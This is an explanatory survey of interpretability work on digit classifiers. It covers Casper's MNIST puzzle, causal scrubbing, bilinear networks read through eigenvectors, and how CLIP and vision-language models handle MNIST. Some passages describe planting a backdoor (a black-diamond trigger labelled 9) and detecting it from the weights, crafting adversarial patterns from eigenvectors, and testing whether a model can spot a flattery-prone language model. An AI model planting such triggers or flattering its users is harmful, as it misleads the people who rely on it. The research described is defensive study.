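Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved it within about two months. The network's last hidden layer has 200 neurons, followed by two logits, one per label. They ran the digits through the network and plotted the first two principal components of the 200 activations, which accounted for about 90% of the variation. The images fell along two lines that met in a V. Images that the network labelled 0 were at the corner, and images that it labelled 1 were further out along the arms. The two arms suggested that an image could get the label 1 in two different ways.

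They then generated, for each of the 200 neurons, the picture that activates it most. Some neurons responded to the shape of a 1, and others to its negative, with ink everywhere except where the 1 has its stroke. The first group pushed images along the right arm of the V, and the second pushed them along the left.

When they added Casper's hint image to the plot, it lay further out on the right arm than any other image. The furthest image on the left arm was an ordinary 0, which wasn't very informative. So they made the negative of the hint image by subtracting each pixel value from 1, and it landed exactly in the direction of the left arm. By their count, 48 neurons detect the 1, 31 detect its negative, and 121 do nothing. All 79 working neurons raise the logit for label 1 and none raises the logit for label 0, so the network outputs 0 when neither group is active.

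### Two forms of one rule

After some trial and error, they wrote the rule as a score. Let x be the pixel values of an image and t those of the hint image, both scaled to run from 0 to 1:

s = Σ xᵢ(tᵢ − ½)

Each pixel of ink on the stroke of the 1 adds up to half a point to the score s, and each pixel of ink elsewhere subtracts up to half a point. The label is 0 if s is between about −68 and −30, and 1 otherwise. This formula gave the same label as the network for 96.2% of images, compared with about half for always guessing the more common label.

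Casper's actual rule looks different. It takes the difference between the image and the hint image at every pixel, ignores the signs and adds up the results, which gives the L1 distance. Small and large distances get the label 1, and medium distances get 0. But for any pixel where the hint image is fully black or fully white,

|xᵢ − tᵢ| = tᵢ − 2xᵢ(tᵢ − ½)

If tᵢ is 1, both sides equal 1 − xᵢ, and if tᵢ is 0, both equal xᵢ. Summed over all pixels, the distance is therefore the total ink in the hint image minus 2s. Apart from the few grey pixels along the edge of the stroke, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had found Casper's rule in another form. The formula and the network disagree on 3.8% of images. The network got 4.4% of test images wrong, so most of the disagreement is probably the network's error.

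The formula also counts many other digits as "similar to a 1". About 17,000 of the 60,000 training images fall on the side of the 1, but fewer than 7,000 of them are 1s. A digit drawn with little ink scores close to zero wherever its strokes are, so it counts as similar. The roughly 14,000 images at the other end have a lot of ink away from the stroke of the 1, as a thick, wide 0 does.

### Why setting neurons to zero misled them

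To test whether the groups of 48 and 31 neurons do what the plots suggested, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first set the neurons' activations to zero. The network then labeled almost every image 1, which made no sense if both groups detected evidence for that label.

Zeroing the neurons that detect the negative did not turn them off, because their contribution is below zero when they have nothing to detect. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the difference between the two logits starts from a fixed +2, and that these neurons together contribute −5 at rest and +5 when active. An ordinary image gives 2 − 5 = −3, so it gets the label 0. Setting the neurons to zero moves their contribution halfway to its active value, so the difference becomes +2 and the label changes to 1.

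They then switched off neurons by replacing each one's activation with the lowest value it takes on any image in the dataset. As expected, switching off the 31 neurons reduced accuracy to chance, about 50%, on images similar to the negative, while switching off the 48 made almost no difference, and the effects were reversed for images similar to the 1.

### Swapping in activations from other images

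Their strictest test used causal scrubbing, a method that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022. If an explanation of a network is right, certain activations should be interchangeable. The researcher replaces those activations with ones the network produced for other images, making all the permitted swaps at once, and checks whether the output stays the same.

Redwood Research prefers swapping in a neuron's activation from a random image to setting the activation to zero. Saying that a neuron doesn't matter usually means that its activation carries no relevant information. It need not mean that the network would work with the neuron stuck at a value it never normally takes. An activation from a random image has a typical size but is unrelated to the current image, so swapping it in tests the claim about information. Replacing an activation with its average has the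 same problem as zeroing it, because there may be no real image that produces that average.

For Casper's network, the explanation allowed these swaps:

| Neurons | Score s of the image | Where the replacement activation comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 121 unused | any | any image |
| 48 that detect the 1 | above −30 | an image with nearly the same score |
| 48 that detect the 1 | below −30 | any other image below −30 |
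| 31 that detect the negative | below −68 | an image with nearly the same score |
| 31 that detect the negative | above −68 | any other image above −68 |

With all the swaps in place, the network still gave its original answer for 93% to 94% of images. Accuracy dropped below 93% only when "nearly the same score" allowed differences of more than about 1%. The explanation does not account for the remaining 6% or so of the network's behaviour.

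Redwood Research acknowledges that the swapping test cannot distinguish two properties that go together throughout the dataset. Casper's distance and the score s are such a pair, so the test would have passed either one. The explanation also begins at the 200-neuron layer, so it describes what those neurons respond to but not how the earlier convolutional layers compute the match.

Casper called the solution a clear win for the field, but regretted the hint. One person used it to find the rule by trying inputs on the network, without looking inside. Casper was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint, though several other people who attempted the puzzles got stuck.

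### A layer that one matrix describes

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn needed the dataset, a hint and a good deal of guesswork. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead changed the network so that its weights are easier to read. (An MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a stack of fully connected layers.)

In an ordinary hidden layer, whether a unit is active depends on the image, so no fixed set of weights describes what the layer does to every image. A bilinear layer drops the non-linear function. Each unit computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them. If x is the list of inputs, and **a**ₖ and **c**ₖ are the two lists of weights for unit k, the unit's activation is

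hₖ = (**a**ₖ · x)(**c**ₖ · x)

Multiplying out the brackets gives a sum over pairs of inputs, xᵢxⱼ, each with its own coefficient. The score for one digit adds up the units with output weights uₖ, which only changes the coefficients. We can collect them in a square table Q, with one row and one column per input:

score = Σₖ uₖ(**a**ₖ · x)(**c**ₖ · x) = xᵀQx, where Qᵢⱼ = Σₖ uₖaₖᵢcₖⱼ

Because xᵢxⱼ and xⱼxᵢ are the same number, replacing Qᵢⱼ and Qⱼᵢ with their average leaves every score unchanged and makes Q symmetric. A symmetric matrix can always be split into eigenvectors, which are directions **v** that the matrix only stretches, so that Q**v** = λ**v**. The factor λ is the eigenvalue. The eigenvectors are at right angles to one another, and if each has length 1, then

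Q = Σ λᵢ**v**ᵢ**v**ᵢᵀ

Putting this into the formula for the score gives

xᵀQx = Σ λᵢ(**v**ᵢᵀx)²

To compute a digit's score, we can therefore take the dot product of the input with each eigenvector, square it, multiply it by the eigenvalue, and add up the results. Terms with positive eigenvalues raise the score and those with negative eigenvalues lower it. The total is exactly the score that the network computes.

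A unit that multiplies two inputs, x₁x₂, is the smallest example. Its two eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and the sum becomes ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². If both inputs are 1, this gives 1 − 0 = 1. If one is 1 and the other is 0, it gives ¼ − ¼ = 0. No weighted sum can reproduce these values, because if each input contributes 0 on its own, the two together also contribute 0.

In the MNIST network of Pearce and colleagues, a first layer turns the 784 pixels p into the inputs x through a matrix of weights E, so x = Ep. Comparing x with an eigenvector is then the same as comparing the pixels with a fixed list of 784 numbers:

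**v**ᵀx = **v**ᵀEp = (Eᵀ**v**) · p

That list has one number for each pixel, so it can be displayed as a 28 by 28 picture. Because the comparison is squared, flipping every sign in the picture does not change the score. An image scores highly if its ink falls mostly on the positive areas or mostly on the negative ones, and poorly if it covers both, because the two cancel out.

### The strokes of a 5

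For the digit 5, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues are far from zero. The pictures for the two largest positive ones show the horizontal stroke at the top of a 5, in slightly different positions. The pictures for the next two show the bottom part of the digit. The negative pictures are harder to interpret, but mostly show strokes that a 5 should not have, such as an upward curve at the top right. For the digit 4, the most important negative picture highlights an area where ink would turn the 4 into a 9.

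The pictures can also explain a particular answer. One badly drawn 5 in the test set matched the positive eigenvectors of 5, 6 and 8 about equally well. The network got it right because the negative eigenvectors counted least against 5. It labelled one 2 as a 7 because the top stroke was straight and the slanted stroke steep, and these matched the main picture for 7 better than they matched the curves in the pictures for 2.

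Deleting all but a handful of eigenvectors for each digit lowered accuracy by only about 0.01%. The eigenvectors are also fairly stable across training runs. Pearce and colleagues trained networks of the same size five times and compared the top eigenvectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity was between 0.8 and 0.9 (angles of about 37 and 26 degrees), and larger networks were generally at the higher end. The runs therefore learned recognisably similar but not identical patterns.

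Training affects how clean the pictures are. Without measures to prevent overfitting, the eigenvectors put large weights on stray pixels near the border, where few digits have any ink. Researchers can see this sign of overfitting without running any test images. When Pearce and colleagues added random noise to the training images, the stray pixels faded and the pictures looked more like digits. Shifting, rotating or blurring the images did not remove the overfitted patches.

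An appendix to the paper reports that noise increases the number of eigenvectors that matter, which contradicts the main text's claim that noise also reduces this number. The appendix is more reliable here because it measures the number directly, as (Σ|λ|)²/Σλ², which equals 4 if four eigenvalues have the same size and the rest are zero. By this measure, weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, reduces the number.

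Pearce and colleagues tested whether the network uses these eigenvectors by attacking it with them. For an eigenvector that supports the digit 3, they calculated a faint pattern that would activate it while leaving other leading eigenvectors alone, and added that pattern to test images. The network made many more mistakes than when they added the same pattern with its pixels shuffled, and the extra mistakes tended to be 3s. For a network trained without noise, a pattern confined to border pixels that fewer than 1% of digits use was enough to mislead it. They calculated these patterns from the weights, without running the network or using gradients. The attacks show that the network does use the eigenvectors.

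### Casper's rule from the weights alone

Pearce and colleagues also returned to Casper's puzzle. Their method does not work on Casper's convolutional network, so they trained a bilinear network on the same kind of labels and decomposed the difference between its two logits into eigenvectors. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and nearly all the others were close to zero. Viewed as an image, the eigenvector for the large one had the target 1 in its positive area and the background in its negative area. An image close to the 1 matches one area and an image close to its negative matches the other. The network squares the match, so both count in favour of the same label. Pearce and colleagues found this without using the dataset or the hint.

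Casper's rule happens to suit a bilinear layer unusually well. The score s gives the label 0 between −68 and −30, which is the same as saying that the label is 1 if

(s + 49)² > 350

This rule is the square of a weighted sum plus a constant, compared with a threshold. A single eigenvector can compute the square if the layer has biases to supply the constants, and Pearce and colleagues report that biases helped a great deal on this task. A rule of a different form might have been spread over many eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues describe the rule as based on cosine similarity, whereas Casper describes an L1 distance, so the two networks may not have learned from quite the same labels.

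The result shows that the method can recover a known rule from a network designed to make that rule readable, but not that someone could have read the rule from the network Casper published.

### When there is no rule to find

Casper set a second puzzle at the same time, using a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It had one layer and learned to give one of two labels to pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112. The secret rule was a short program with square roots, a remainder and several conditions. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* shows that the network had learned a much cruder rule, which computed two filters over the grid of possible pairs and gave the label 1 when both were above a threshold. Under the swaps that this explanation allows, the network still got 94.1% of the labels right, compared with 98.6% normally.

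They could explain the network, but they could not recover Casper's program, and they argued that nobody could. The network had memorised the training pairs in compressed form and filled in the gaps between them. They did not see this as a failure, because they wanted to know what the network does, and knowing the original program would not have helped them predict its behaviour.

Casper accepted the solution but drew a more pessimistic lesson. If networks mostly interpolate between examples instead of learning programs, researchers should not expect to find neat algorithms inside them. Even a full account of a network might teach us little about the subject it was trained on. The two positions are compatible, since one is about predicting a network and the other about learning from it. For digit networks, though, the puzzle weakens the first result. The MNIST network had a simple rule because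 Casper's rule was a comparison with one image, which a small network can learn directly.

Casper also called both puzzles "completely toy" and argued that future ones should not be. Each had taken two fairly experienced researchers about 24 working hours. Casper thinks a field that works only on convenient tasks will not keep up with the systems people use.

### From digit networks to larger ones

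The digit network was convenient to study partly because its neurons fell into clean groups. Sharkey and colleagues note that single neurons in larger networks usually respond to several unrelated things, so sorting them by type does not work. They write that the field still has "considerable distance to cover" before it reaches most of its goals.

Explanations also fit worse as they become more specific. When Redwood Research tested its own account of a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced, a loose version of the explanation recovered 88% of the network's performance and a more detailed one 72%. These figures are shares of the loss, so they can't be compared with the 93% for Casper's network. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, later wrote that the method's main contribution was negative results, and doubted that anyone had ever explained a non-toy network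 very faithfully. Redwood stopped working on interpretability a few months after publishing. Another commenter replied to Shlegeris that the method had confirmed explanations of several toy networks, including Casper's two.

Work on bilinear networks has extended further beyond digits than work on Casper's puzzle did, but with limitations at each step. Pearce and colleagues found a part of a six-layer language model that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not". Two eigenvectors were enough to approximate it, with a correlation of 0.66. They say they chose this example because it was clear. They also could not work from the weights alone, because a middle layer has no output labelled "5" to start from. To find meaningful outputs, they had to use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on data to break activations into many features, few of which are active at once.

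In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) extended the method to a deeper network, with three bilinear layers, trained on SVHN, a set of house numbers cut from street photographs. The network got about 85% right, against 87% for an ordinary network of the same depth and 23% for a linear classifier. The leading eigenvector for each digit again looked like that digit. But the first two layers did little except add up their inputs, since terms that involve no multiplication made up about 90% of the size of their weights. This allowed Dooms and colleagues to trace eigenvectors from the last layer straight back to the pixels. A network in which every layer multiplied its inputs would be a harder test, and they expect deeper models to be more difficult to interpret.

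In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) compare two bilinear networks by calculating, from the weights alone, how closely their outputs would agree on average over all possible random-noise inputs. To test this, they trained a network on house numbers, then planted a backdoor by marking 10% of the training images with a small black diamond and labelling them 9. The network learned to classify 96% of marked images as 9, while its accuracy on ordinary test images stayed at 81%. The table shows how sharply different measures separated copies of the network saved before the backdoor from copies saved after it.

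| Measure of similarity | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on ordinary images | 0.09 |
| Direct comparison of the weights | 0.15 |
| New measure, all ten outputs | 0.24 |
| New measure, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on marked images | 0.62 |

The last row is the strongest signal, but only someone who already knows about the diamond could use it. The new measure found the change without that knowledge and traced it to the right digit. However, it compares saved copies of the network, so it cannot be used with only the finished one. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also applied the measure to a two-layer language model, but acknowledge that the measure does not cover most designs in current use.

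That restriction matters less if people are willing to build bilinear networks. Pearce's group found that a small bilinear language model needed about 6% more passes through the data to match the usual design, but no more computing time. However, *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports that bilinear layers perform worse than standard ones in some settings, and proposes a replacement function meant to close the gap while keeping the weights readable. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey of the wider mathematics, ranks interpretability among the least developed uses of tensor methods.

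Researchers can also give a network's weights to a large language model and ask what the network does. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of small convolutional networks, about 125,000 numbers each, as plain text and without tools. One set of networks had learned to read KMNIST, a collection of Japanese characters in MNIST's format. Claude worked out from the weights that the images were grey, with sparse strokes on a dark background, but wrongly identified the dataset as MNIST, with 80% and 85% confidence. Ahmed's preparation of the images had shifted their background value towards MNIST's, which may explain part of the mistake.

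A cleaner test used CIFAR-10 photographs. Ahmed renumbered one network's outputs, and Claude still found the four for vehicles but gave them animal names, following the dataset's usual order. It had found a real pattern in the weights but taken the class names from memory. A person who sees a 5 in an eigenvector after being told that the network classifies digits could make the same mistake. Ahmed ran most tests only once, and following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be beyond any reader, so the experiment doesn't show what a model with tools could do.

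Ahmed's study responded to Takehi and colleagues, who reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can read and edit weights directly. GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small language model's weights, which raised that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such an edit shows that weights can be improved directly, but Ahmed points out that the editor may have found it by search rather than by understanding. GPT-6 Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was prone to flattery. It could do so when it was also able to inspect their attention patterns, which come from running the models on text.

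## What large pretrained vision models make of digits

The small networks that researchers have analysed learned a single task from labelled images. Large vision models learn from millions, sometimes billions, of images before they are used for a particular task. Few of those images look like MNIST digits, so MNIST tests how well this training carries over to an unfamiliar kind of image.

### Choosing among ten captions

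CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder that turns a picture into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a text encoder that turns a caption into a list of the same length. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained both encoders on 400 million pictures from the internet, each with its accompanying text. At each step, they took 32,768 pictures with their captions and adjusted the encoders so that each picture's embedding pointed in nearly the same direction as its own caption's embedding and away from those of the other 32,767 captions.

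This training involves no fixed list of classes, so the user can supply one in words. That makes zero-shot classification possible, which means labelling images of a dataset on which the model was given no labelled examples. For MNIST, the user writes ten captions, such as *a photo of the number "3"*, and runs them through the text encoder. CLIP then embeds the digit and compares it with each caption. If I is the embedding of the image and T₃ that of the caption for 3, then

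probability of 3 = exp(s × cos(I, T₃)) / (the same expression summed over all ten captions)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, and s is a scale that CLIP learned in training, capped at 100. As a made-up example, suppose s is 100 and the image has a cosine of 0.27 with the caption for 3, 0.25 with the caption for 8 and 0.22 with each of the others. The 3 then gets a probability of 0.84 and the 8 gets 0.11, the same as if a classifier had produced logits of 5 for the 3, 3 for the 8 and 0 for each of the other digits.

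If every embedding has length 1, each cosine is a weighted sum of the numbers in the image embedding I. Zero-shot CLIP is therefore a linear classifier on the image encoder's output. It differs from a linear probe in that its weights come from ten captions instead of being learned from labelled digits.

The wording of the captions affects the weights, and therefore the score. Radford and colleagues found that putting quotation marks around the number helped on datasets of text and digits. They also averaged the embeddings of several differently worded captions for each class. Together, better wording and averaging added almost five points of accuracy over 36 datasets.

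### Behind the raw pixels

The best CLIP model got 88.4% of the MNIST test digits right in 2021, which was worse than a linear classifier on the pixels.

| Classifier | Labelled digits it learned from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with captions | none | 88.4% |
| Linear classifier on raw pixels | 60,000 | 92.5% |
| Best linear probe on 56 other pretrained models | 60,000 | 98.9% |
| Linear probe on CLIP | 60,000 | 99.2% |

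The comparison is somewhat unfair to CLIP, because the pixel classifier was trained on 60,000 labelled examples. With only 100 examples, the simple classifiers in Nielsen's textbook reached nearly 75% accuracy. However, CLIP's developers repeatedly checked its scores on full validation sets while designing it, so the test was not strictly zero-shot.

Radford and colleagues attributed the low score to CLIP's unfamiliarity with such images. They searched its 400 million training pictures for images similar to MNIST digits, both by meaning and for near-copies, and found almost none. CLIP did better on typeset words, which are common online. They concluded that CLIP does little about neural networks' tendency to fail on unfamiliar data. Instead, it relies on its training set being so large and varied that no data will be unfamiliar, which they called "a naive assumption" that MNIST easily violates.

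The last row of the table complicates this explanation. The image encoder had processed hardly any handwritten digits in MNIST's style, yet its output separates the ten digits almost perfectly. The weakness must lie largely in the matching of pictures to captions, since the captions' embeddings do not point towards the groups the image encoder forms.

A probe on untrained convolutional layers already gets about 98%, though, which makes the 99.2% less impressive. Most of the 56 other models also scored between 97% and 99%, so probing on MNIST hardly distinguishes one pretrained network from another. One of them, a ResNet trained on ImageNet photographs, scored 98.5%, while Doumbouya and colleagues got only 57.4% with a shallower frozen ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 probably also had the information needed to tell the digits apart, and its low score probably reflects how they prepared the digits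 or trained the new layer. Radford's group tuned each probe separately for each dataset.

### Size, captions and resizing

The models in the CLIP family differ enormously in their MNIST scores. Some use a ResNet as the image encoder (RN in the table), and RN50x4 and RN50x16 use about 4 and 16 times the computation of a ResNet-50. The other models use a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into square patches and lets each patch use information from all the others. B and L stand for base and large, and the number after the slash is the width of a patch in pixels.

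| Image encoder | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet | Zero-shot accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| RN101 | 62.2% | 59.3% |
| RN50x4 | 65.8% | 75.2% |
| RN50x16 | 70.5% | 80.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.6% | 56.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.3% | 87.2% |
| ViT-L/14, larger input images | 76.2% | 88.4% |

Among CLIP models, moving from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 adds 7 points of accuracy on ImageNet and 31 on MNIST. ViT-B/16 beats RN101 by 6 points on ImageNet but trails it by 3 on MNIST. The 88% on MNIST that one CLIP model gets is therefore a very poor estimate for some of the others.

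*MYOPIA* (Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues, 2026) tested ViT-B/32, which has the coarsest patches in the family, on 1,000 MNIST digits, 100 of each. With a single caption for each class, "a photo of a" followed by the class name, the model got 21.6% right. Replacing each name with a sentence describing the digit raised the score to 32.7%. *NeuroCLIP* (2023) reports a similar spread between models on N-MNIST, a version of the digits recorded as a stream of brightness changes. When these recordings were converted back into still images, zero-shot accuracy was 46% for RN101, 39% for ViT-B/16 and 22% for ViT-B/32. Eight labelled examples per digit raised all three to between 84% and 90%.

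Most CLIP models take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so using them on MNIST means enlarging each digit eightfold in both directions. The resizing method determines whether the strokes come out blurred or blocky. Radford's group noticed that two copies of the same picture, resized by different methods, sometimes had surprisingly dissimilar CLIP embeddings, especially if the picture contained fur or stripes. Digits have no such texture, but they do have sharp edges, so the resizing method may affect their embeddings too.

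Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, ran CLIP twice on each of 13 datasets, including MNIST. In one run they resized every image straight to 224 by 224, and in the other they resized it to 64 by 64 first, for a fair comparison with image generators that work at the smaller size. Their own method adds noise to an image, uses the generator to remove it once for each caption, and picks the caption that gives the most accurate restoration. It therefore classifies by generating, much as ABS does with its ten digit models.

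Scores for newer models need the same care. *IndicFairFace* (2026) lists top-5 accuracies on MNIST of 85.1% for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and 90.9% for a version of SigLIP 2, a more recent model of the same kind. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the right digit is among the model's five best guesses, so random guessing among the ten digits gets 50%. Researchers still use MNIST for such comparisons, and *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) includes it as both a zero-shot and a linear-probe test.

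### Naming a digit and describing its shape

A vision-language model connects an image encoder to a language model, so a user can ask about a picture in ordinary words. Mesabah and colleagues gave the same 1,000 digits to three of these models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen-VL Max and Meta's LLaMA-3.2 11B. They asked for the digit in three ways. The first was a direct request to choose one of the ten classes. The second, tried on only 100 digits, let the model reason step by step before answering. The third required the model to answer a chain of questions about the digit's shape.

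| Model | Direct request | Step-by-step reasoning | Chain of shape questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 94.0% | 34.6% |
| Qwen-VL Max | 94.4% | 86.0% | 29.3% |
| LLaMA-3.2 11B | 59.3% | 71.0% | 7.7% |

GPT-4o scored 91.5% on 1,000 images, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way, so its score is not clearly different from the 92.5% that a linear classifier gets on pixels. All three models are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, and Mesabah and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to newer models, so the direct scores are best read as results for an earlier generation.

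The gap between the first and last columns is more interesting. The eight questions form a decision tree, which a language model wrote and a person corrected. The first is how many loops the digit has. Each answer rules out some digits and determines the next question, until one digit remains. The model answers each question in a new request with the image attached and cannot change earlier answers, so one wrong answer rules out the correct digit permanently.

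Errors therefore build up quickly. When shown an image, GPT-4o answered 63% of the individual questions correctly. If its errors were independent, it would answer two questions in a row correctly 40% of the time and three 25% of the time. Its actual score of 34.6% lies between these figures. Across the three models' 3,000 answers, the direct request was right and the chain wrong 1,779 times, while the reverse happened 43 times.

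Mesabah's group repeated the single questions without an image, giving only the digit's name, to find out why the models had answered them incorrectly. A model that has learned the shape of a 6 should be able to give the number of loops in it.

| Model | Correct answers from the digit's name | Correct answers from the image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen-VL Max | 51.6% | 24.0% |
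| LLaMA-3.2 11B | 35.8% | 40.7% |

Mesabah and colleagues interpret the first two rows as showing that the models can describe the features of a digit class but fail to find them in an image. That may be right for GPT-4o, but Qwen-VL Max's 24% is too low for this explanation. Seven of the eight questions have two possible answers and the other has three, so random guessing would get between a third and a half of them right. A score below that suggests a systematic mismatch, such as answers in a form that the scoring program did not accept, or questions whose expected answers do not fit real handwriting. For example, a 4 has a loop only if the writer closes the top. The test with images also used only three to five examples of each digit.

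Strict scoring explains part of the failure. For 18.6% of digits, the scoring program could not find any of the expected answers in the model's reply at one or more steps of the chain. Accepting number words and reordered phrases raised the three models' average score on the chain from 23.9% to 28.6%. On 20 test digits, GPT-4o scored 35% whether or not it was shown the full list of digits at every question.

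A model that names 94% of digits correctly but cannot answer questions about their loops and strokes probably does not name them by first describing those features. The evidence comes from a single tree, and Mesabah's group acknowledges that different questions might narrow the gap. All three models also did 5 to 19 points worse on the direct request when the prompt included a written description of each digit and a caption for the image.

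The wording of the direct request also adds uncertainty. On traffic signs, ten paraphrases gave Qwen-VL Max accuracies between 5.6% and 47.1%. For MNIST, Mesabah and colleagues compared only four wordings on 20 digits. The best and worst wordings differed by five points, or one of the 20 digits, for both GPT-4o and Qwen-VL Max. A check this small can rule out a collapse like the one on traffic signs, but little else.

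### A language model that reads pictures of text

*Pixology* (Tatariya, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) used MNIST to study PIXEL, a language model that processes text as images. A program draws the text on a strip 16 pixels high and cuts it into 16-by-16-pixel patches. PIXEL learned from English Wikipedia and a collection of books by filling in hidden parts of the strip. It needs no vocabulary, so it can handle virtually any script.

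Tatariya's group tested how well PIXEL works as a vision model by comparing it with ViT-MAE, a network of the same design that learned by filling in hidden patches of photographs. After further training on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, PIXEL got 52% right and ViT-MAE 83%. A network of the same size that started from random weights got 42%. Colour photographs may have put PIXEL at a special disadvantage, because it had learned only from black-and-white text. Digits are a fairer test, since they look much like text.

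Tatariya and colleagues shrank each MNIST digit to 16 by 16 pixels, so that it filled exactly one patch, and trained a small classifier on the output of each of PIXEL's 12 layers. Accuracy was highest at the first layer and fell from there. In the lower layers, PIXEL was also less accurate than ViT-MAE. PIXEL did better on their tests of grammar and meaning in its later layers, and they conclude that it is more a language model than a vision model.

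The digit result fits this conclusion but is weak evidence on its own. A transformer works mainly by combining information from different patches, and a digit that fills one patch gives it nothing to combine. The first layer is also closest to the pixels, and a linear classifier can already identify most digits from pixels alone. PIXEL was trained on whole sentences and was never trained to tell a handwritten 4 from a 9. Without a raw-pixel baseline, the falling curve may only show that its layers gradually distort the representation of an isolated character.

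### Is "one more than two" a direction?

People connect a handwritten 3 with three raised fingers, although the two pictures look almost nothing alike. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) tests whether vision encoders also represent this connection. If a network represents the step from 2 to 3 as a direction in its embedding space, it might use the same direction for digits and fingers, or a separate one for each kind of picture.

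They used 100 images showing a 2 and 100 showing a 3 for each of four image types: MNIST digits, raised fingers, drawn dots and rendered spheres. They paired each 2 with a different 3 of the same type. Ideally, the two images would differ only in the number, but no one writes a 2 and a 3 that are otherwise identical. So they chose the pairs by the distance between the images' embeddings, with the same kind of optimal matching that Yadav and Bottou used to link MNIST with its reconstruction. A thin, slanted 2 should then be paired with a thin, slanted 3.

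For pair k, let Δₖ be the embedding of the 3 minus the embedding of the 2. The direction consistency within one type of image is

the average over all pairs k of cos(Δₖ, the average of the other 99 Δ's)

This score is 1 if all the steps from 2 to 3 point the same way and near 0 if their directions are unrelated. The average compared with pair k has to leave out pair k itself. Otherwise each step would partly match itself, and even 100 unrelated steps would score about 0.1.

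To compare two types, Sonthalia's group averaged the 100 steps from one type, such as MNIST, and measured the cosine of this average with each step from the other, such as fingers. As a baseline, they repeated every measurement with random pairs of images in place of the matched ones. A result counts only if it is significantly above this baseline, at a level of 0.05 divided by 16, the number of comparisons for each model. The fragmentation score is the share of the 12 comparisons between different types that fail this test. It is 0 if every pair of types shares some of its direction and 1 if none does.

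In all 46 encoders tested, the step from 2 to 3 had a consistent direction within a single type of image. Between types, only 46.9% of the 552 comparisons were above the baseline.

The supervised encoders learned from photographs with class labels, MAE by filling in hidden patches, DINOv3 from images without labels or text, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with captions. The table gives one example of each.

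| Encoder | Consistency within a type | Comparisons between types above the baseline | Of these, comparisons that involve MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised transformer | 0.45 to 0.59 | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 (0.03) |
| MAE | 0.52 to 0.67 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
| DINOv3 | 0.47 to 0.61 | 6 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
| CLIP | 0.51 to 0.74 | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 (0.13 to 0.26) |
| SigLIP | 0.65 to 0.86 | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 (0.17 to 0.39) |

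The supervised transformer has a fragmentation score of 0.67 and CLIP a score of 0. DINOv3 falls in between. Its directions for dots, fingers and spheres, where a 3 shows one more object than a 2, are partly shared, but its direction for MNIST shares nothing detectable with any of them. A handwritten 3 does not contain more objects than a handwritten 2, so an encoder cannot link the digit to the fingers by counting. Captions are a plausible source of the link, since people write "3" and "three" about all sorts of pictures. But the encoders also differ in size and training data, and Sonthalia and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause.

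Within-type consistency is easy to achieve. Any encoder that puts the 2s in one group and the 3s in another will produce steps that point in roughly the same direction, and raw pixels might well do so too, because 2s and 3s differ in fixed places on the grid. The argument therefore depends on the comparisons between types.

### How much of the direction is shared

The cosines between types are small even for CLIP. The average step for MNIST digits has a cosine of 0.26 with the single steps for fingers, but part of the reason is that single steps are noisy. They also contain differences in the shape, position or lighting of the hands, and these lower the score within a type as well. If all the steps for fingers have about the same length, dividing the between-type score by the within-type score for fingers removes this effect and leaves the cosine between the two average directions:

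0.26 / 0.74 ≈ 0.35

Starting from fingers and testing on MNIST also gives 0.35 (0.23 / 0.66), so the correction seems sound. A cosine of 0.35 is an angle of about 70 degrees, where identical directions are 0 degrees apart and unrelated ones are 90. For SigLIP the angle is about 63 degrees. In both models, the steps from 2 to 3 for digits and for fingers partly align, but their directions are far from identical.

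The same calculation limits what can be concluded from the 46.9%. The supervised transformer's one significant result for MNIST, with dots, has a cosine of only 0.03. With 100 steps, the test can detect an overlap that small, but the two average directions are still nearly at right angles. A comparison that fails the test may also have some overlap, too small to detect with 100 pairs.

Sonthalia and colleagues also tested whether the direction from one type of image could be used to classify another type. They subtracted the average embedding of the new images from each new image's embedding, and labelled the image a 3 if the remainder pointed along the direction. This needs no training on the new type, only ten labelled images to estimate the average. Encoders with higher consistency between types tended to classify more accurately. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.77, so about 88%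 of pairs of encoders ranked in the same order on both measures.

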